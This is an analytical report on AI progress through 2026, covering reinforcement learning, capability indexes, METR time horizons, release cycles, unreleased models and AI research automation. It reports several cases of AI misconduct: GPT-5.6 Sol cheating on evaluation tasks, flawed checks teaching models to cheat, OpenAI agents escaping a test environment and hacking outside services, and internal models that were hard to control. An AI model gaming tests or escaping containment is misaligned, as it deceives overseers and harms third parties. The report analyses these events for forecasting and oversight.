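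DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without showing it any examples of reasoning. During training, its answers grew longer, it rechecked its steps more often, and its accuracy on the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 16% to 71%. OpenAI had reported similar figures in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). GPT-4o solved 12% of the AIME problems and o1 solved 74%, or 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer. These effects are hard to separate because the training rewards any reasoning that reaches the right answer, and longer reasoning often does.

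### Models with equal loss and different scores

The best evidence that reinforcement learning added to models' abilities comes from a comparison by Kaplan. If two models have the same pretraining loss but very different abilities, most of the difference probably comes from what happened after pretraining. The table shows the figures as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and, for OpenAI's models, also in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The AECI is Anthropic's own version of the capability index. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

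| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | almost the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | almost the same for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

On Anthropic's scoring, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Epoch AI's own index shows the same pattern, with GPT-4o at 128.8, GPT-4.5 at 137.6, o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining.

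Some of the gain came without long reasoning. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commonly called "Claude 3.6", gained three points without an extended reasoning stage. Claude 3.7, which offered extended reasoning, gained another seven.

Even when loss is equal, reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement, because labs also train models on worked examples after pretraining. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a closer comparison because they started from the same pretrained network. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index and R1 scores 139.7. At the pace before reasoning models, frontier models would have taken about 13 months to improve by 6.6 points. DeepSeek later reported that R1's extra training used about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3, so the gain required about 5% more computing.

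### New ability, or better use of old ability?

Pachocki argues that the various methods labs use mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Raschka similarly thinks pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets it apply what it knows.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found some evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. They gave pretrained models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. For example, a model that solves a problem 2% of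 the time has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the 2% to 60% would make the model far more useful without enabling it to solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

*ProRL* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, reported a different result. After much longer training on more varied tasks, its model solved some problems that the original model failed however many attempts it had. Both results come from small models and may not hold for frontier models. If Yue and colleagues are right about large models too, reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the model already has, and its gains will run out unless pretraining keeps improving. If the Nvidia result holds more widely, reinforcement learning can improve models much further before it reaches a limit.

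### The break in the capability index

Epoch AI extended its index back to December 2021 and found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward. Counting only models without long reasoning, from 2023 onward, lowers the earlier rate to 6 points. The speedup began before OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, which makes it harder to attribute to reinforcement learning, the usual explanation.

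The fitting method may explain part of this. Suppose scores jumped by five points in September 2024 and then rose by 14 points a year instead of six. A fit that requires the two trend lines to meet would put the bend about seven and a half months before the jump, in early 2024. But progress had also sped up among models without long reasoning. Their best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 134.3 in October, or about 12 points a year, so part of the acceleration probably came from other improvements.

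Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted results from the following six months. Three of the four measures had clearly sped up. The best description overall used one straight line for reasoning models and another for other models, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper did almost as well, so the test does not rule out continuing acceleration.

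The three measures are not independent, because all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easy. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning task, with no outside tools. The gains may therefore not carry over well to unfamiliar conditions, though WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

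### Time horizons

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most human times come from paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience. The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of this form:

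probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chances varied a lot between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can run. On tasks they complete, models are usually several times faster than people.

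METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Estimates made after METR added longer tasks in January 2026 give a doubling time of three to four months for models released since 2024. A horizon that doubles every seven months becomes 3.3 times as long in a year, compared with 8 times for a doubling time of four months and nearly 11 times for three and a half. After two years, it would be 11 times as long if it doubled every seven months and 116 times as long if it doubled every three and a half.

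As a rough check, points on Epoch AI's index can be converted into doublings of the time horizon. When the index launched, five points corresponded to about one doubling, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. At that rate, a gain of six points a year would mean a doubling about every ten months, and 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

By mid-2026 METR had few tasks long enough to test the newest models. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, so its horizon depended on how METR scored those runs. The last column shows the horizon's implied doubling time over the 11 months between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6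 Sol.

| Scoring of the runs with cheating | Time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 4.8 months |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 2.2 months |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | under 1.6 months |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Even the strictest implies a doubling time shorter than the original seven months, but a claim that it has fallen to two months would depend mostly on how cheating is counted.

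METR's measurements have other limitations. In its January update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. The paid professionals also lack the background knowledge of someone who does such work every day, so METR thinks their times are probably too long. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier work. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

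### The mathematics results of 2026

In about two years, reasoning models went from high-school competitions to famous open problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project says about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

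Later in October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November OpenAI published AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the same month.

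Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check a formal proof line by line. But the results do not show how much of the progress came from reinforcement learning, because pretraining improved over the same period and each probably made the other more effective. In the example of eight attempts, a pretrained model that solves a problem 1% of the time instead of 0.1% produces almost ten times as many useful groups. Separating the two contributions would require a comparison like the one between V3 and R1, which share a pretrained network.

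### Compute, checkable rewards and the one-time gain

Reinforcement learning provides little information for the computing power it uses. A model may write 10,000 tokens and receive a single mark of right or wrong, which is at most one bit. In pretraining, 10,000 tokens would provide 10,000 corrections.

Reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute at first, so large increases in it added relatively little to the total. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 5, roughly the ratio for R1. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 105 to 150, an increase of 43%. Another tenfold increase quadruples the total to 600, and a third brings it to 5,100. A lab can make the first increase within months, but by the third it has to wait for new data centres. On this view, the fast progress after 2024 was a one-time gain, and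 the pace should fall back once reinforcement learning uses a large share of the compute.

Growth in the best ECI score did not slow in the first half of 2026. The score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This is only moderate evidence against a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, because faster progress in pretraining could have made up for slower gains from reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If Anthropic's acceleration was the same change arriving later, it would fit a one-time gain at each lab.

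The need for checkable rewards is a second limit on reinforcement learning. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A lab cannot easily reward a model for choosing a good research direction when it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

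Even in programming, automatic checks miss a lot of what people want. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of software projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests and would have rejected about half. A faulty check can also teach a model to cheat. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents of unintended model behavior. Adding more environments will therefore not help much unless their checks are good.

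### A new source of progress that spread quickly

A forecast made in June 2024 by extending the old trend from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 would have put the best model at about 142 two years later. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in Epoch AI's later data, more than three years ahead of that forecast at the old rate. This is evidence for the fast scenario because a change in training method made progress much faster, few trend-based forecasts allowed for it, and the first large gains needed little extra hardware. Another such change could come with as little warning.

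The size of the speedup, however, is evidence against a sudden takeover. Progress roughly doubled in speed and stayed at the new rate long enough for people to notice. A takeoff lasting weeks would require progress to become dozens of times faster.

The reinforcement learning method used for o1 also spread quickly. The Decoder reports that the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that a model has typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. Even o1, which gave OpenAI a head start, did not lead for long. A sudden takeover by one lab requires a large advance that is hard to copy. This advance was fairly large, but other labs could copy it easily.

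Suppose a reader thinks that an unexpected doubling of pace is twice as likely if the fast scenario is right as if it is wrong, and that rivals copying o1 so quickly is a third as likely. Together, these multiply the odds of the fast scenario by two thirds and would lower a 25% chance to about 18%. A reader who has already counted the copying of o1 as evidence about rivals' lags should leave it out here, and the doubling of pace alone would then raise 25% to 40%.

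## What do shorter release cycles and unreleased models show?

A lab can release a better model without repeating pretraining by running reinforcement learning on a network it has already pretrained. OpenAI and Anthropic released a leading model about every two months in 2026, compared with every four to six months in 2023 and 2024. Up to mid-2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose no faster as releases became more frequent. Both companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so release dates are an incomplete record of their progress.

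### Release dates since 2023

The table lists the main models from three leading American labs. It leaves out most small models, coding-only versions and some minor updates.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (Nov) | Claude 1 (Mar), Claude 2 (Jul), Claude 2.1 (Nov) | PaLM 2 (May), Gemini 1.0 (Dec) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May), o1-preview (Sep) | Claude 3 Opus (Mar), 3.5 Sonnet (Jun), updated 3.5 Sonnet (Oct) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Feb), Gemini 2.0 (Dec) |
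| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (Feb), o3 (Apr), GPT-5 (Aug), GPT-5.1 (Nov), GPT-5.2 (Dec) | 3.7 Sonnet (Feb), Opus 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep), Opus 4.5 (Nov) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar), Gemini 3 Pro (Nov) |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 (Mar), GPT-5.5 (Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (Jun), GPT-6 Astra (Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (by Nov) | Opus 4.6 (Feb), Mythos Preview (Apr, restricted), Opus 4.8 (May), Fable 5 (Jun), updated Fable (Sep), Fable 5.2 (Nov) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb), Gemini 4 (by Nov) |

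These dates give the following average intervals, in months:

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 2025 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 2026, to November | 2.2 | 1.9 |

Choosing different models would change the averages, but probably not the direction. Google's average stayed near six months through 2025, so not every lab sped up.

Most of OpenAI's extra releases reused an old base model, the network produced by pretraining. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. Of the six OpenAI models in the table from September 2024 to December 2025, only GPT-4.5 had a new base. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o. The next new base probably took at least another year, because the loss of OpenAI's released models began to fall quickly only after February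 2026. So new base models did not arrive steadily faster, even though new versions did.

Anthropic's first two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, which suggests that the company used the same base model for eight months. The loss fell with Mythos Preview and again with Fable 5.2, but the company could have lowered it either by training a new network or by continuing to train an old one.

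### Why the intervals shrank

Reusing a base model saves a lot of computing and time, as DeepSeek showed when it turned V3 into R1 at small cost. AI tools are also doing more of the engineering. In February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that OpenAI's latest model had helped to train itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reported that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. Such help could shorten the work on each release, though coding is only part of that work.

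Competition gives labs a reason to release small improvements early. A company that waited six months to release several together would spend much of that time selling a weaker product than its rivals. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November. OpenAI then released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1.

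Some releases have little to do with ability. Anthropic's September 2026 update to Fable and Mythos addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Governments can also affect release dates. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives complained to Axios in June about ad hoc decisions on access to frontier models.

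### Gain per month, not releases per year

Suppose one lab releases a model every month and each is one unit better than the last. Another releases a model every six months and each is six units better. Both gain 12 units a year, although the first has six times as many releases. If the first lab began releasing every two weeks with half a unit of gain each time, it would still be progressing at the same speed. Frequency matters only when multiplied by the size of the steps:

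gain per month = releases per month × average gain per release

The ECI lets us check this against real releases. The best ECI score rose by just under 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5's release in August 2025. The release counts below cover all three companies in the first table.

| | September 2024 to August 2025 | August 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 9 | 12 |
| Releases per month | 0.83 | 1.19 |
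| Index points gained per month | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Index points gained per release | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Releases became about 43% more frequent, but the average step became about 30% smaller, so the pace did not change. Shorter cycles up to June 2026 are therefore almost no evidence of acceleration. The period since then may be different. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued for slowing down partly because AI had been advancing drastically fast since about that summer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, can see models that outsiders can't, but a rapid succession of public releases would not be enough to confirm his claim.

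Frequent small releases also give everyone else more warning. If the two labs in the example release each improvement as soon as it is ready, the public is on average half a unit behind the first lab and three units behind the second. Just before a release, the gap is almost one unit for the first lab and almost six for the second. Governments, security teams and rivals can respond to the first lab's progress in smaller steps. This advantage disappears if the lab releases its weaker models on schedule but withholds its strongest ones.

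### The models that stay inside

Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release these models. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some people think the companies should stop training new ones.

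Some evidence of what these models can do is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model produced the hundreds of mathematics results posted in October. But Mills also reports that the internal models have not reached the point of far surpassing human intellect in nearly every field.

The companies' own loss figures allow a rough estimate of the gap between released and unreleased models. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased November model equals about two months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate, or 16 months at its earlier rate. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's strongest unreleased model equals about six and a half months at the rate of progress from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. These estimates cover only pretraining, and reinforcement learning could make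 the real gaps larger or smaller.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, so a gap of several months between training and release is not new. But some strong models may now never be released, even though their developers use them, and a list of public releases would leave these models out. In August 2026 Anthropic described a "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, and Anthropic described the model as one of many exploratory versions.

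This revives the worry about a hidden lead, but inside a company that everyone already knows about. Suppose two labs have equally good public models, but one has an internal model ten index points stronger than its public one, and the other has one only two points stronger. The labs would look tied to outsiders, but at 14 points of progress a year, the first would be about seven months ahead. It could use its internal model to speed up research without letting rivals distil it.

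There is no evidence so far that either company has such a lead over the other. The reports describe strong internal models at both, and both published the losses of unreleased models within about two weeks of each other. More than two dozen people talked to a reporter about the problem. A company would therefore struggle to hide an extraordinary model for long, though it could still conceal how the model worked. A hidden lead of months is plausible, and much more so than one of years. Even a few months could matter a lot if one lab's research sped up sharply.

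### What embedded evaluators can see

Outside evaluators who work inside a lab can learn about models that customers never use. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees' access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

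With employee-like access, evaluators can talk to researchers, look at how staff use an internal model and check whether the company's safeguards work as described. They would be much more likely than outsiders to notice that research had suddenly sped up. But redactions can leave the public with little more than the evaluators' conclusions, as in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. A small team can also miss things in a company with thousands of employees, and a rival without evaluators doesn't have to reveal what it has.

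Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require this kind of access at every frontier company. He also wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally. Such a rule would cover models like Model 2, which rules that apply only at release would miss.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Because of the incident and early signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while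 it secured its research environments and expanded monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs continued.

The pause barely affected the release dates. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September. That was a little over two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, about the company's average gap for the year. Much of OpenAI's other work had continued during the pause, and most of the chips freed from Astra-class training had been reassigned to other models.

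On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, and that no incident prompted the delay. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would use the chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably expose the company if it used the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead.

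The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The table compares the delay with other ways of slowing down, including a waiting period before a lab may use a new model for AI research. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days.

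| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
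| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | An intelligence explosion | about 1 year |

The last estimate comes from Dean and Larsen, and the others from Lifland. The waiting-period estimates assume that the lab keeps waiting throughout the takeoff, and all of them are very uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that during each wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

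Starting a pretraining run late sets progress back even less, because training methods keep improving before the run starts. Suppose a run would have taken 100 days if started in November, and the compute needed for the same result falls sixfold a year. Six weeks later, the run needs about 19% less compute, so it takes 81 days on the same chips. It starts 42 days late but finishes only 23 days late. Meanwhile, the lab can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning and use them for research, which further reduces the delay's effect on overall progress.

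Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could erase a good part of Anthropic's lead in pretraining, even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only days. It is also some evidence that a leading lab will accept a competitive disadvantage for safety, though a small one compared with that of stopping research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, had already told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace at Anthropic were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing.

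Kahn reports that OpenAI's Pachocki hopes and expects voluntary slowdowns to become common. Release dates would then be an even poorer guide to progress, because a long gap could mean either that a lab had failed to build a better model or that it had built one and was withholding it.

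## How much AI research can AI systems now do?

By autumn 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs, and OpenAI's agents finished without help almost half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people gave them. People still made most decisions about what to study. In two outside tests that covered a whole research project, the agents could run experiments but did not produce a worthwhile result.

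### The stages of AI research

Economists who study automation often break jobs into tasks using O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations. The entry closest to AI researcher includes tasks as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions involving computers. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of more than sixty tasks, grouped into six stages.

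| Stage | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside research |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 3 it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. These ratings are subjective, and a task list based on human work could miss research methods that suit only AI.

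OpenAI used the six stages to sort the tokens that its coding agents produced in 2026. A coding agent is a model that can edit files, run commands and check the results by itself. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output. Token counts understate the importance of planning, because a decision to use thousands of chips for a month may take only a paragraph.

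Building is probably the most automated stage of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a few percent of the code merged into the company's codebase before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. These figures don't measure how much of the work Claude does, because engineers still set the goals and review the results.

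Success varies a lot between kinds of task. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). An agent watching a training run can compare it with earlier runs. Serving code is probably harder to check, because it has to be both correct and fast across a large system.

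Agents have also become useful for analysis, at least when something has broken. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours, when people would normally have needed two to three days.

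Several teams at OpenAI held sessions where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is anecdotal, but it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of how often agents succeed.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he believed the company would have an automated research intern by September 2026. In July 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. In September OpenAI said it had reached the goal and was making strong progress toward building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

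OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, and human direction can include correcting the agent partway through a task. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

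OpenAI's November figures count only tasks that agents completed without intervention. The last column compares the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

If success on the shorter tasks rose steadily, it passed 35% in early July. Agents therefore needed about three months to do as well on tasks twice as long, which is close to METR's doubling time of three to four months for the time horizon.

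The two measurements agree much less about how long a task agents can manage. GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of at least 11 hours on METR's tasks, but in October OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the times it gives for humans to complete them are probably too long, so an 11-hour horizon may correspond to only about three hours of a lab's everyday research.

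Use of AI agents has grown faster than their success. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. A researcher could reach that ratio by running four agents at once for a little over six hours. The ratio measures running time rather than useful output. It includes all the time spent on failed attempts, but an agent that succeeds may do several hours of human work in one hour.

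The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI put the figure at $2,400 in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day. OpenAI counts managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers, so these figures cover more than the people who design experiments.

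### How the labs judge success

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the researcher's agent had succeeded. People do not check every task. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could greatly affect the reported success rate. If 30 of every 100 tasks had no clear outcome and agents succeeded at 46% of the other 70, or about 32 tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%, depending on how many of the unclear tasks succeeded.

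Anthropic uses Claude to judge whether a coding session succeeded without the user having to correct the agent. By this measure, Claude's success on the most open-ended problems reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These problems have no clear specification, and the engineer may not know what an answer would look like. A user who does not notice a mistake will not correct it, so hidden errors could raise the score. The 76% cannot be compared with OpenAI's 35% or 46%, because the companies sort their tasks differently and use different judges.

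Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and they probably keep the ones they expect an agent to fail. The measured success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks is 46%, but it covers only the tasks they hand over. If they hand over half of their tasks of this length, and agents would succeed at only 10% of the rest, then agents could do 28% of them overall.

Researchers' choice of which tasks to delegate can distort the trend in success rates in either direction. If they learn what agents are good at and delegate more of that work, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. The rate can also stay flat while agents improve, if researchers begin to trust them with harder work. OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, so its figures may understate the improvement. Sorting tasks by length corrects for only part of this, since one three-hour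 task can be much harder than another.

Anthropic also estimates that the share of its research that AI does under light supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This measure is more relevant to an automated takeoff than AI's share of code, because it excludes work that people closely direct. The other 74% includes closely directed AI work and work that people did themselves.

### Better ways to measure automation

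*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far automation has gone and whether people can still oversee the research. One is a randomised comparison of people and AI, which would remove the bias that arises when researchers choose which tasks to give the AI, but takes much more effort than a staff survey. Other measures track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, how often it uses AI in high-stakes decisions, and what its AI systems are permitted to do.

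Another proposed measure is capital's share of research spending. Suppose a researcher costs a company $4,000 a day. If the researcher uses $600 of AI a day, AI accounts for 13% of the combined cost. At $2,400 a day, the share is 38%. A full calculation would also include the chips used for experiments. The share could rise because AI was replacing people or because researchers were running more agents with little benefit, so it would have to be read alongside other measures.

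Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that increasingly uses AI for high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-written work. Either change alone might be harmless, but both together would be a serious concern. They suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. OpenAI's November report already covers two related subjects: how researchers spend their time and how the use of agents compares with labour costs.

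### Inventing a training method

An outside test can give every model the same problem, whether or not a researcher would have delegated it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training a language model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, worth thousands of dollars.

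The score was the share of SDPO's improvement that the new method achieved:

share of gain = (new method − baseline) ÷ (SDPO − baseline)

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% under generous scoring, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only improvements within the rules. Sol also seems to have copied the method from earlier ones it had access to. According to the full report by Owen (2026), Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

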